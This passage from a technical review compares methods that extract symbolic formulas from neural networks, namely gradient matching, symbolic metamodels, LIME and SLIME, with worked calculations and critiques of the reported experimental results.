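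Fitting a separate formula to each component of the unit gradients would require no change to the library, but the fitted components might not match the gradient directions of any function. In three or more variables, a smooth field of directions can match the gradients of a function only if it meets Jacobi's integrability condition, which Hosoya (2025) sets out in *An Equivalence Result on the Order of Differentiability in Frobenius' Theorem*. The field (−x₂, 0, 1), for example, violates this condition. Wetzel's search avoids the problem because each candidate is itself a function.

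The theory does not guarantee that a short match exists. The logit always belongs to its own class, so g = f is a perfect but useless answer, as Bigoni and colleagues point out for their own problem. Limits on operations and nodes make an answer readable, but if the network's decision has no short formula, the search will find only approximate matches.

### The loss and the angle between gradients

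Let uᵢ be the network's unit gradient at data point i and vᵢ the candidate's. Wetzel's loss is the mean squared distance between them:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − vᵢ‖²

Expanding the square gives ‖uᵢ‖² + ‖vᵢ‖² − 2uᵢ·vᵢ. Both vectors have length 1, and the dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle θᵢ between them. Each term is therefore 2 − 2cos θᵢ, and

L = 2 − 2 × (mean of cos θᵢ)

So minimising the squared error is the same as maximising the average cosine similarity. Suppose the network computes the product x₁x₂ from the first section and the candidate is the sum x₁ + x₂. Their gradients are equal at (1, 1), so the loss there is 0. At (2, 1), the gradients are (1, 2) and (1, 1), so the cosine is 3/√10, or 0.949, and the loss is 0.10. The search can use points like (2, 1) to reject the sum.

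The cosine formula assumes that neither gradient is zero. Wetzel's algorithm leaves zero gradients unchanged, so a constant candidate, whose gradient is zero everywhere, gets a loss of 1 at every point where the network's gradient is not zero. This loss is lower than that of any formula whose average cosine is below 0.5, including a correct formula with the wrong sign, whose loss is 4.

Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) handle the sign differently in an earlier method, *AI Feynman 2.0*. They train a network on a table of data, then use its gradients to break the unknown formula into simpler parts. They derive the same chain-rule relation, but with a plus-or-minus sign, and base their score on 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine.

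| Angle between the gradients | Squared-error loss | One minus the absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 90° | 2 | 1 |
| 180° | 4 | 0 |

Ignoring the sign at each point separately accepts more than reversed formulas. If the network computes x₁ and the candidate is x₁², the gradients point the same way for positive x₁ and opposite ways for negative x₁. The absolute cosine is 1 in both cases, although x₁ cannot be reconstructed from x₁². The reverse case, where the network computes x₁² and the candidate is x₁, is acceptable to Udrescu and colleagues because they allow any outer function, including a square. Wetzel wants the outer function to be one-to-one, which rules out both matches. Averaging the cosines before taking the absolute value would accept −g and still reject both matches when the data are balanced around zero.

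The loss that Bigoni and colleagues use also ignores the sign, but it does not normalise the network's gradient. For a single formula, it is the mean of ‖∇f‖² sin² θ, so errors in direction count more where the output changes quickly. They prove, under some assumptions, that the mean squared error of the best fit φ(g) is at most a constant times this loss, so a small loss guarantees a good approximation of f. A loss on normalised gradients gives no such guarantee, because a slight error in direction can cause a large error in the output where the gradient is long. However, Bigoni's loss gives more weight to regions where φ is steep, and Wetzel wants to ignore the steepness of φ.

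### Formulas for some of the inputs

Gradient directions can also reveal a formula for a group of inputs inside a larger function. If f has the form φ(h(x₁, x₂), x₃), the ratio of its partial derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ depends only on h, so it does not change with x₃. Udrescu and colleagues test for this before they search for h, which avoids searching for a formula that does not exist. The function x₁x₂x₃ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃, an example from Filom and colleagues, fails the test. Its partial derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are x₂x₃ + 1 and x₁x₃ + 1, and their ratio changes with x₃ unless x₁ and x₂ are equal.

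Wetzel's method searches for one formula that covers all the inputs of one neuron. Wetzel acknowledges that the method cannot recover a concept spread over several neurons.

### Why ELU instead of ReLU

The definition of H(g) requires f to be continuously differentiable, which rules out ReLU networks because their gradients jump. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the gradient jumps from (1, 4) to (3, 3), a turn of 31 degrees. Between jumps, a ReLU network's gradient is constant. The gradient of a smooth formula such as x₁x₂ turns gradually, so it cannot match these directions exactly, even if the network approximates the formula's values well.

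Wetzel therefore recommends the ELU for hidden layers:

ELU(z) = z for z > 0, and eᶻ − 1 for z ≤ 0

The ELU's slope is 1 for positive z and eᶻ for negative z. Both expressions approach 1 at z = 0, so the slope is continuous, and so is the gradient of the whole network. Wetzel compared several activation functions and found the fewest numerical artefacts with the ELU.

Wetzel also advises against sigmoid and tanh in hidden layers. Both are smooth, but their derivatives almost vanish at large positive and negative inputs. The ELU's derivative almost vanishes only at large negative inputs. The advice about tanh may not apply to every network, since Udrescu and colleagues used tanh in all four hidden layers of their network and still recovered many formulas from its gradients.

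The advice helps someone who trains a network with interpretation in mind. Replacing the activation in a trained ReLU network would change the function that the formula is meant to explain. Wetzel notes that the definitions could be extended to functions with finitely many smooth pieces, but the artefacts near the joins would remain.

### What the directions leave out

The functions g, g + 5 and 3g have the same normalised gradients, because adding 5 leaves the gradient unchanged and multiplying by 3 changes only its length. Any increasing distortion of g, such as g³ + g or eᵍ, also has the same normalised gradients. The search can therefore return whichever version is shortest. For positive inputs, log x₁ + log x₂ has the same gradient directions as x₁x₂, but x₁x₂ needs fewer nodes. Wetzel considers this freedom an advantage, since the search uses no nodes on constants that do not affect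 the direction.

The search can recover constants that set the balance between inputs. At (1, 1), the gradient of x₁² + 2x₂² is (2, 4) and that of x₁² + 3x₂² is (2, 6). These point in different directions, so the search can distinguish the coefficients 2 and 3.

If f depends only on x₁, its unit gradient is (1, 0) where f rises and (−1, 0) where it falls. These directions show which input matters and where f switches between rising and falling, but not its shape. An exponential, a cube root and a straight line all rise throughout, so the search would return x₁ for each of them.

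Once the search has found g, a second step can restore the missing parts by fitting φ to the pairs of g(x) and f(x) across the data points. This fit has a single input, however many inputs the network has. For a classifier, it may be enough to find the threshold, the value of g at which f crosses zero. In the opening example, (x₁x₂)³ + x₁x₂ − 2 is zero when x₁x₂ = 1, which recovers the rule x₁x₂ > 1. If the search had returned 0.5x₁x₂, the threshold would be 0.5 and the rule would be the same.

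Wetzel describes the same two steps for a network trained to predict a number. Suppose it has learned

G(x₁, x₂) = a / (exp(bx₁ + c·sin(dx₂)) + 1)

The first step, matching gradients, gives z = x₁ + (c/b)·sin(dx₂), which contains the constant d and the ratio c/b. Ordinary symbolic regression on one variable then finds a/(exp(bz) + 1), which gives a and b. If a and b are positive, G falls as z rises, so Wetzel's loss would return −z instead of z, but the second fit compensates for the change of sign.

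The second fit also tests the first, because if f is a function of g, the pairs of g(x) and f(x) lie on a single curve. Patel and Wetzel plot the neuron's values against the known correct formula to show how strongly the neuron distorts it, and say the method does not need these plots. Plotting the neuron's values against the recovered formula does not require knowing the correct one, and can expose a failure that the gradient loss misses. In the counterexample with x₁², where the loss is zero, the points would fall on two straight lines, f = g for positive x₁ and f = 2g for negative x₁.

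## Tests of gradient-matched formulas on classifiers and hidden neurons

Two papers test gradient matching on problems whose answers the researchers already knew. Wetzel applied it to classifiers trained on artificial data, and Patel and Wetzel applied it to hidden neurons in networks that had learned matrix invariants and conserved physical quantities. The search usually returned the expected formula or one close to it. However, knowing the answer made the task easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers could recognise the right formula among several candidates.

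### Six classifiers with known boundaries

For each experiment, Wetzel drew 10,000 data points with 1% multiplicative noise and used a formula to divide them into two classes. The network was trained on the points and their classes, without access to the formula. It had two hidden layers of 1,000 ELU neurons each and one output, with about a million weights in total. To discourage overfitting, training penalized large weights and randomly dropped 20% of the hidden neurons. The gradient search then looked for a matching formula of at most 30 nodes.

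| Experiment | Inputs | Boundary between the classes | Formula recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | x₁² + 2x₂² = 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| 2 | 2 | x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² = 5 | −0.712x₁ + x₂ |
| 3 | 3 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) = 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| 4 | 3 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ = 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃ |
| 5 | 3 | x₁ exp(−0.5(x₂² + x₃²)) = 0.2 | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) |
| 6 | 6 | x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) = 1 | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) |

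Wetzel counts four of these as exact recoveries of the functional form and two as very good approximations. The recovered constants are off by about 0.5% in experiment 4 and 4% in experiment 5. The table gives the formula for experiment 4 after a rescaling, which the paper describes as dividing by 0.32 and squaring. The square is probably a misprint, because dividing 0.32·exp(x₁ − x₂) − x₃ by 0.32 already gives the formula in the table, and squaring would change it.

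The table compares each formula with the rule behind the labels, although the method is meant to explain the network. If the formula matches the rule, the network has probably learned the rule and the search has found it. A mismatch could come from an error in either the network or the search. The formula and the rule differ in form only in Experiments 2 and 6.

### A straight line in place of a curve

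In experiment 2, the search returned a linear formula for a curved boundary. The following explanation is a hand calculation, not from the paper. The target's partial derivatives are 2x₁ + 3x₂ and 3x₁ + 4x₂. Their ratio is 2/3 when x₂ is zero and 3/4 when x₁ is zero, and it stays between those values whenever both inputs are positive. The gradient of a linear formula with a ratio of 0.712 is therefore within 2 degrees of the target's gradient at every such point. This gives a loss below 0.001, which a longer formula could barely reduce.

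This explanation works only if the inputs were positive, and the paper does not give their ranges. At (−1, −1), the target's gradient is (−5, −7), which is almost exactly opposite to (0.712, 1), so the loss there would be close to its maximum of 4.

The minus sign in the printed formula is probably another misprint. For positive inputs, the gradient of −0.712x₁ + x₂ is about 70 degrees away from the target's, which gives a loss of about 1.35, higher than the loss of 1 for a constant. With a plus sign, the formula fits the target and is consistent with the paper's next step.

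In that step, Wetzel treats the linear formula as a distorted version of the target. Dividing 0.712x₁ + x₂ by 0.712 and squaring it gives x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², whose coefficients are close to the target's 1, 3 and 2. But someone who did not know the target would have no reason to square the formula. The squared formula, (x₁ + 1.40x₂)², is also constant along straight lines because it depends only on x₁ + 1.40x₂. Since the target, (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂), is constant along curves, no distortion of the linear formula can equal it.

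The difference hardly matters for classification on positive inputs. Along the true boundary, 0.712x₁ + x₂ varies only between 1.56 and 1.59, so a threshold of about 1.58 would reproduce nearly all the labels. That variation is about the size of the noise in the data, so the labels contained little evidence of the curve. The formula may describe the network well on positive inputs, but it would mislead anyone who used it elsewhere. At (−2, −2), the target is 24, far above the boundary value of 5, while the linear formula gives −3.4, far below its threshold.

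### A difference in place of a quotient

Experiment 6 used the quotient N/D, where N is x₁x₂ and D is (x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)². The search returned N − D. Wetzel suggests that the algorithm probably found a Taylor approximation, 1/(1 + x) ≈ 1 − x, and dropped the constants because they do not affect the gradient. Near N = D = 1, the quotient is indeed approximately 1 + N − D.

Another possible explanation, which the paper does not give, is that the network learned something closer to the difference N − D than to the quotient N/D. Since D is positive, N/D exceeds 1 exactly when N − D exceeds 0, so both formulas have the same decision boundary, even where N and D are far from 1. Training rewards a network for putting each point on the correct side of that boundary, which either formula does. A difference is also easier for a network to represent, because the quotient grows without limit as D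 approaches zero. If the network did learn something like the difference, the search explained it correctly and only looks like a failure when its formula is compared with the target.

Computing the loss of both formulas at points away from the boundary could help decide which explanation fits the network better. The quotient's gradient points in the direction of ∇N − (N/D)∇D, and the difference's gradient is ∇N − ∇D, so their directions match on the boundary, where N/D is 1. At a point where N/D is 2 and the gradients of N and D have equal length, the angle between the two formulas' gradients is about 18 degrees, for a loss of 0.10.

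Under Wetzel's definition, N/D and N − D express different concepts because the difference cannot be reconstructed from the quotient. For example, the quotient is 2 both when N = 2 and D = 1 and when N = 4 and D = 2, but the difference is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. One cannot tell from the labels alone which of the two concepts a network has learned. In an earlier version of the paper, Wetzel called it a central open question why a neuron should contain the concept far from the boundary.

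### Formulas fitted to the labels

If the aim is only to find the rule behind the labels, a network may be unnecessary. Symbolic classification searches for a formula that separates the classes directly. Wetzel first mentioned this comparison as future work, expecting the network to be the better learner, and later ran it on the first six experiments with the same search library and the same limit of 30 nodes. The search minimised the hinge loss:

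L = (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢT(xᵢ))

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and T is the candidate formula. A point adds nothing to the loss if T has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

Symbolic classification found the exact boundary in experiments 1, 3 and 4, but Wetzel reports that it found nothing meaningful in experiments 2, 5 and 6. Unlike gradient matching, it also recovers the threshold, but it uses nodes to do so. Gradient matching also gets more information from each point, because with six inputs a gradient direction contains five independent numbers, while a label is one of two values.

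The comparison favours gradient matching, but it covers only six cases, and two of the three differences are less clear than they look. If the inputs in experiment 2 were positive, a short linear rule would have classified almost every point correctly. Either the search on the labels missed that rule, or Wetzel did not count it as meaningful despite crediting the gradient search for a linear formula. In experiment 5, gradient matching found the correct formula, but in a flat part of the Pareto front, where a user would have had little reason to choose it.

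Experiment 7 shows why a formula fitted to the labels can classify well but fail to explain the network. The data contained two correlated products, so one was enough to separate the classes. Symbolic classification returned a formula with a single product, while gradient matching showed that the network used the sum of the two.

Gradients reveal this just as they separated x₁² from x₁x₂ in the first section. Suppose x₁x₂ equals x₃x₄ at every data point, so either product fits the labels as well as their sum does. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the gradient of the sum is (1, 1, 1, 1) and that of x₁x₂ is (1, 1, 0, 0). The angle between them is 45 degrees and the loss is 0.59, so a search on the gradients can reject the single product if the network computes the sum.

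The penalty on large weights, which grows with the square of each weight, may explain why a network would use both products. Putting a weight of 1 on one signal adds a penalty of 1, while putting a weight of 0.5 on each of two identical signals gives the same output and adds only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A formula that uses both products therefore reflects how this network was trained, and the labels are no reason to prefer it.

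The distinction matters if new data breaks the correlation, so that one product changes without the other. The network's output would respond to a change in either product, but the label-fitted formula would respond to a change in only one of them. Because integrated gradients is computed from the same network, it would probably also have shown that the network used the inputs in both products, but it would not have shown that the inputs combine in pairs.

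### Hidden neurons trained on triplets

In Wetzel's experiments, labels told the network where the boundary was. Patel and Wetzel used Siamese networks, which learn from comparisons between inputs. Each training example is a triplet: an anchor A, a positive example P that shares some property with the anchor, and a negative example N that does not. The same network f processes all three and, in these experiments, turns each into a single number. Training minimises

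L = max(0, (f(A) − f(P))² − (f(A) − f(N))² + α)

The constant α sets how much farther from the anchor the negative example must be than the positive one. With α = 0.5 and outputs of 2.0 for A, 2.1 for P and 3.0 for N, the expression is 0.01 − 1 + 0.5, which is negative, so the loss is zero. Without α, the network could reach zero loss by giving every input the same output.

For moving particles, the anchor and the positive example are the positions and velocities of one particle at two moments, and the negative example comes from a different trajectory. A particle's energy stays the same while its position and velocity change, so the network can identify the particle by computing its energy, without being given energy values or a formula. It could equally well compute a distorted version of the energy, which is why Patel and Wetzel match gradients instead of values.

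For matrices, Patel and Wetzel made the positive example from a matrix A by calculating MAM⁻¹ with a random invertible matrix M. This similarity transformation changes the entries of A but preserves its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and its determinant. The networks tended to learn the trace. To get them to learn the determinant, Patel and Wetzel gave all three matrices in a triplet the same trace, so that it could no longer be used to tell them apart. A researcher could look for further invariants by holding each one fixed after finding it.

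### Twelve invariants

The next table lists all twelve experiments. The Lorentz transformations in experiments 6 and 12 convert measurements between observers moving relative to each other. E and B are the electric and magnetic fields, x is position, v is velocity and t is time.

| Experiment | Inputs | Invariant | Known formula | Formula recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Trace, 2 × 2 matrix | A₁₁ + A₂₂ | (A₁₁ + A₂₂)/(−0.878) |
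| 2 | 4 | Determinant, 2 × 2 matrix | A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁ | A₁₂A₂₁ − A₁₁A₂₂ |
| 3 | 9 | Trace, 3 × 3 matrix | A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ | the same |
| 4 | 9 | Sum of principal minors, antisymmetric 3 × 3 matrix | A₁₂² + A₂₃² + A₁₃² | A₁₂A₂₁ + A₂₃A₃₂ + A₁₃A₃₁ |
| 5 | 16 | Trace, 4 × 4 matrix | A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ + A₄₄ | the same |
| 6 | 6 | Inner product of E and B | E₁B₁ + E₂B₂ + E₃B₃ | the same |
| 7 | 2 | Energy | ½v² + ½x² | v² + x² |
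| 8 | 2 | Energy | ½v² + sin(x) | v² + sin(x) + sin(x) |
| 9 | 2 | Energy | ½v² + ½x² + ¼x⁴ | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| 10 | 2 | Energy | ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1) | v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684) |
| 11 | 4 | Angular momentum | x₁v₂ − x₂v₁ | x₂v₁ − x₁v₂ |
| 12 | 4 | Spacetime interval | t² − x₁² − x₂² − x₃² | x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − t² |

Patel and Wetzel report that all twelve formulas match the correct ones. Five of them, in experiments 1, 2, 4, 11 and 12, have the opposite sign, which is harmless here because the triplet loss uses only squared differences and so does not determine the sign of the neuron's output.

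The energy formulas are all about twice the usual ones. Doubling saves nodes by removing the factor ½ and leaves the gradient directions unchanged. In experiment 10, it also turns exp(x + 1) into 2exp(x + 1), which equals exp(x + 1 + ln 2), or about exp(x + 1.693). The search returned exp(x + 1.684), whose values are about 0.9% too small. The 1.684 is better understood as a fitted constant with a small error than as a simplification of 1 + ln 2, which is how Patel and Wetzel present it. In experiment 9, the doubled coefficient should be 0.5, and the recovered 0.513 is 2.6% too large.

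Experiment 4 is another case of correlated inputs. In an antisymmetric matrix, the diagonal is zero and A₂₁ = −A₁₂, so A₁₂² and −A₁₂A₂₁ always have the same value. Their gradients differ, however, because the square depends on one entry and the product on two. The search chose the products, which also appear in the general formula for this invariant:

A₁₁A₂₂ + A₂₂A₃₃ + A₁₁A₃₃ − A₁₂A₂₁ − A₂₃A₃₂ − A₁₃A₃₁

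The network had a reason to use the general form, because the positive examples in its training triplets were usually not antisymmetric.

The recovered formula still lacks the three products of diagonal entries. The derivative of the general formula with respect to A₁₁ is A₂₂ + A₃₃, which is zero when the diagonal is zero. Patel and Wetzel computed gradients only at the antisymmetric anchors, where the diagonal is always zero, so the search could not have detected the missing terms. A gradient search can miss terms whose derivatives are zero at all of its data points.

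Some of the training tasks also had more than one possible answer. The electromagnetic field has a second invariant, |B|² − |E|², and the particle in experiment 11 conserves energy as well as angular momentum. A single neuron could satisfy the triplet loss by computing either quantity or a mixture of both. A mixture might have no short formula, so the clean results depend partly on the networks having learned one simple quantity.

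### Choosing a formula without the answer

Patel and Wetzel chose, from the list of formulas that each search returned, the one that most closely matched the correct expression. Their results therefore show that the correct formula was on the list, which is a weaker result than identifying it. A scientist looking for an unknown law could not choose this way, because they would have no correct expression to compare the formulas with.

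Both papers observe that the correct formula often comes where the loss drops most steeply from one formula to the next. That could serve as a selection rule, but experiment 5 of the classifier tests was an exception. A fair test would fix the rule in advance and count how often it picks the right formula. Wetzel also suggests discarding formulas that combine physical units inconsistently, which would help only when the inputs have units.

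In experiment 9, a user could choose the wrong formula for the energy. One candidate used exp(x²), which expands to 1 + x² + ½x⁴ plus higher terms, so it agrees with the doubled energy up to the fourth power of x. It is also shorter than the correct expression. Its derivative is only about 3% too large at x = 0.5, but almost three times the correct value at x = 1.5. A user with data near zero could reasonably prefer the exponential and then make large errors outside that range.

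Patel and Wetzel had a similar problem with some networks, which had learned a polynomial approximation to the desired expression. They corrected this by sampling data from a wider range, which changed the networks to fit the known law. But the polynomial was presumably the right explanation of the original networks, since it described what the neuron computed. Researchers with a fixed set of measurements may be unable to widen the range, and if they don't know the law, they might not notice that anything needs correcting.

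The problems were also small. The largest had 16 inputs, and its answer was a sum of four of them. In the experiments on traces, the neuron's output was almost a linear function of the trace, and Patel and Wetzel acknowledge that other methods might interpret such a neuron. None of the experiments involved images or text, where a network may not compute anything that has a short formula.

The evidence so far comes from two papers that share an author. Wetzel published the classifier study in *Machine Learning: Science and Technology* in 2025, and the work on hidden neurons is its main extension. There appear to be no independent replications. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic explanation in deep learning by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, recommends measures of faithfulness and studies with users. The gradient-matching experiments measure success mainly by how closely the result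 resembles a known formula, and they do not test whether reading a formula helps people understand the network.

Neither paper applied integrated gradients to its networks. Patel and Wetzel say comparison with other methods is impossible because no other general method extracts formulas from hidden neurons. A narrower comparison would still be possible using the trace of a 4 × 4 matrix, which depends on only four of the 16 entries. One could check whether integrated gradients gives the other 12 attributions near zero, and how many networks and data points each method needs to identify the right four.

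## Formulas fitted to a network's outputs

Fitting a formula to a network's outputs is simpler than gradient matching, which needs access to the network's derivatives. A program runs the network on many inputs and searches for a formula that gives nearly the same values. This also works on models without useful gradients, such as ensembles of decision trees, whose output is a step function. However, the formula has to reproduce the output's scale and curvature, which gradient matching ignores.

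### Symbolic metamodels

Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, call such a formula a symbolic metamodel, meaning a model of a model. They scale every input to lie between 0 and 1 and look for the formula g that minimises

ℓ(g, f) = ∫ (g(x) − f(x))² dx

where f is the network and the integral covers all possible inputs. In practice, the program estimates the integral from points drawn uniformly at random. The inputs vary independently at these points, which avoids the problem of correlated inputs, but many of the points may look nothing like real data.

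PySR changes the form of a formula in jumps, for example by replacing a sum with a product. Alaa and van der Schaar instead use Meijer G-functions, a family in which one kind of function changes gradually into another as certain parameters change. The general definition is an integral in the complex plane, but one of the simplest members has a single parameter b:

G(x; b) = xᵇe⁻ˣ

Setting b to 0 gives e⁻ˣ, and setting it to 2 gives x²e⁻ˣ. In another branch of the family, which has four parameters, the values (1, 1, 1, 0) give log(1 + x), and (½, 1, ½, 0) give 2 arctan(√x). Cosines and Bessel functions are also special cases. The user chooses the number and arrangement of the parameters in advance, and the program tunes their values.

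Gradient descent can do this tuning because the parameters are continuous. Suppose the network computes xe⁻ˣ, the formula is xᵇe⁻ˣ, and the search starts at b = 0. At x = 0.5, the formula gives 0.61 and the network gives 0.30. The formula's derivative with respect to b is xᵇe⁻ˣ ln x, or −0.42 here, so raising b brings the formula closer to the network. Repeating this over many points moves b towards 1. As when PySR tunes its constants, the derivative is the formula's, and the only information used from the network is its output, which is 0.30 in this example.

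Most parameter values give functions with no familiar name. After gradient descent, the program checks whether the result belongs to a class the user allows, such as polynomials or closed-form expressions. If not, it tries random nearby parameter values, and if those fail, it substitutes a polynomial approximation.

Each G-function takes one variable, so a network with several inputs needs a combination of them. The theory allows sums of functions applied to other sums, which can represent any continuous function. The implementation uses a simpler form:

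g(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ(xᵢxⱼ)

This excludes some short formulas, such as x₁x₂x₃. It also excludes the paper's own illustration, a risk score for heart disease that depends on age x₁ and blood pressure x₂:

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂(1 − x₂e^(−x₁))

With two inputs, the mixed second derivative of the simpler form depends only on the product x₁x₂. For the risk score, that derivative is 1 at (1, 0.5) and 0.39 at (0.5, 1), although the product is 0.5 at both points.

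*Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a later method from the same group that uses a variant of projection pursuit. Projection pursuit adds up functions of weighted sums of the inputs. These functions can add up to a product of inputs, since x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4.

### Importance scores from a formula

Differentiating a metamodel gives importance scores without further queries to the network. At (1, 1), the derivative of the risk score is 1 with respect to age and 0.26 with respect to blood pressure. The mixed second derivative is 1, so the effect of age increases with blood pressure. Alaa and van der Schaar derive such scores from a second-order Taylor expansion, in which the first derivatives measure each input's own effect and the mixed derivatives measure interactions.

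In their first experiment, they fitted metamodels to four known functions and compared the results with those of gplearn, a symbolic regression program. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always predicting the average.

| True function | Closed-form metamodel | R² | gplearn | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−3x) | x^0.000004 · e^(−2.99x) | 0.999 | x² − 1.9x + 0.9 | 0.970 |
| x/(x + 1)² | x/(x + 1)² | 0.999 | 0.7x/(x² + 0.9x + 0.75) | 0.981 |
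| sin(x) | 1.4x^1.12 | 0.999 | −0.17x² + x + 0.016 | 0.998 |
| J₀(10√x), a Bessel function | an equivalent Bessel function | 0.999 | −x(x − 0.773) | 0.116 |

The tiny exponent in the first row is a leftover from tuning a parameter such as b. The formula printed for sin(x) must contain an error, because at x = 1 it gives 1.4 instead of 0.84, and its R² between 0 and 1 would be about −0.1. None of gplearn's formulas contains an exponential or a sine, so the program may not have had those operations available. If so, the comparison is weak evidence of which search is better.

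In the next experiment, Alaa and van der Schaar used the metamodel to explain neural networks with 200 hidden units. They trained the networks on three artificial datasets with ten inputs, where they knew which inputs mattered for each example. They ranked the inputs by the metamodel's first-order scores, without using its interaction scores, and compared the rankings with those from four attribution methods: DeepLIFT, LIME, SHAP (which is based on Shapley values) and L2X (which learns to select informative inputs). The metamodel performed about as well as L2X. The comparison did not include IG.

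In the medical example, the metamodel explained XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, instead of a network. XGBoost predicted five-year mortality for 2,000 breast cancer patients with an AUC of 0.833, compared with 0.762 for PREDICT, an established risk equation. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived. Alaa and van der Schaar argue that clinicians could use the metamodel as a transparent version of XGBoost, but 0.833 is XGBoost's AUC, and the metamodel's could be lower. Reviewers for NeurIPS 2019, the conference that accepted the paper, also discussed the limited evaluation and whether the formulas were interpretable.

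### Local formulas: LIME and SLIME

A formula that only has to match the network near one input can be much shorter. LIME usually fits a linear model to the network's outputs at generated points, giving more weight to points closer to the input. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that LIME minimises the sum of the fitted model's disagreement with the network and a penalty for complexity. The linear model's coefficients serve as importance scores.

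Like the gradient, LIME can fail to distinguish a product from a sum. If its sample points lie symmetrically around (1, 1), it gives x₁x₂ the coefficients (1, 1), the same as for x₁ + x₂. The coefficients also depend on the size of the neighbourhood. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted simple models around one input of a small network and found that a coefficient changed from positive to negative as the neighbourhood shrank.

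A formula fitted around one input can include products and curves. GPX, a method from *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models* (2020), evolves such a formula from points near the input. On regression problems, its average error was 0.065, compared with 0.083 for a local decision tree and 7.577 for LIME. LIME's errors had a standard deviation of 37, so a few very large errors probably account for most of its average.

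SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, adds real data to the generated points. Random changes often produce unrealistic inputs, and *SLISEMAP* (2022) gives the example of replacing pixels with noise, which seldom yields a natural-looking image. The version in SymTorch works as follows:

1. Find the J real data points nearest to the input x*.
2. Generate further points around x* from a Gaussian distribution, by default with half the variance of those neighbours.
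3. Run the network on all the points.
4. Use PySR to search for a formula s that minimises the weighted error.

The error in the last step is

Σ π(zᵢ)[f(zᵢ) − s(zᵢ)]² + M Σ [f(zⱼ) − s(zⱼ)]²

The first sum covers the generated points, with weights π(z) = exp(−‖x* − z‖²/σ²) that decrease with distance from x*. The second covers the real neighbours, which all have weight M and keep the formula accurate on realistic inputs. By default, SymTorch uses ten neighbours and no generated points, so users have to request the generated points, which help to separate correlated inputs.

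SymTorch's *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)*, a tutorial, applies the method to a network that separates two interlocking spirals. With 50 neighbours and 10,000 generated points, the search found a short rule for predicting class 1, x₁ > 5.84, whose loss was about 16,000 times lower than that of a constant. The program instead selected a longer rule:

(0.049·cos(x₂) + 0.540)·x₁ > 2.907

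PySR's selection score measures how much the logarithm of the loss falls for each added node. The longer rule had a loss of exactly zero, so its score was infinite. The rule's boundary oscillates between x₁ = 4.93 and x₁ = 5.92 as x₂ changes. It would continue to oscillate indefinitely outside the neighbourhood, a pattern unrelated to the spirals.

### SLIME and LIME on eight datasets

Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on eight tabular datasets, six for classification and two for regression. They trained a network with two hidden layers on each dataset and explained its output at five random inputs. SLIME used 10 to 100 real neighbours and 500 generated points. They then tested how well each method predicted the network's outputs at 500 new points from the same neighbourhood.

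For classification, KL divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the network's at the explained input, and is 0 for a perfect match. Weighted cross-entropy measures the disagreement across the neighbourhood, and lower is better. Agreement is the weighted share of points where the predicted class matches the network's. The averages below are hand calculations from the results for the five inputs.

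| Dataset | Inputs | KL: LIME | KL: SLIME | Cross-entropy: LIME | Cross-entropy: SLIME | Agreement: LIME | Agreement: SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 70% | 100% |
| Pima Diabetes | 8 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 33% | 99% |
| Wine | 13 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1.36 | 0.33 | 100% | 100% |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 1.03 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 62% | 100% |
| German Credit | 61 | 1.32 | 0.00 | 2.11 | 0.51 | 81% | 81% |
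| Adult | 108 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 3.72 | 67% | 85% |

Tan and colleagues state that SLIME outperformed LIME on every measure, but on Adult its average cross-entropy was more than five times LIME's. Most of the difference comes from one input with a cross-entropy of 15.94, where SLIME's formula probably produced values that are not valid probabilities. Across all 30 inputs, SLIME had a lower cross-entropy than LIME on 24, a higher one on four, and the same on two.

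The gap between SLIME and LIME is larger on the regression datasets, but curved formulas may not be the cause. LIME's average weighted R² was −36.4 on California Housing and −20.1 on Concrete, compared with 0.12 and 0.22 for SLIME. A linear model fitted by least squares to points from the test neighbourhood cannot have a negative R² on those points, because it could always predict their average. With 500 points and eight inputs, it should do almost as well on new points from the same neighbourhood. LIME's poor scores must therefore come largely from its settings.

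Tan and colleagues ran the LIME library with its defaults, which sample across the whole training set and sort numerical inputs into bins. LIME therefore probably fitted a wider region than the one they tested. A fairer comparison would fit a linear model to the same points as SLIME.

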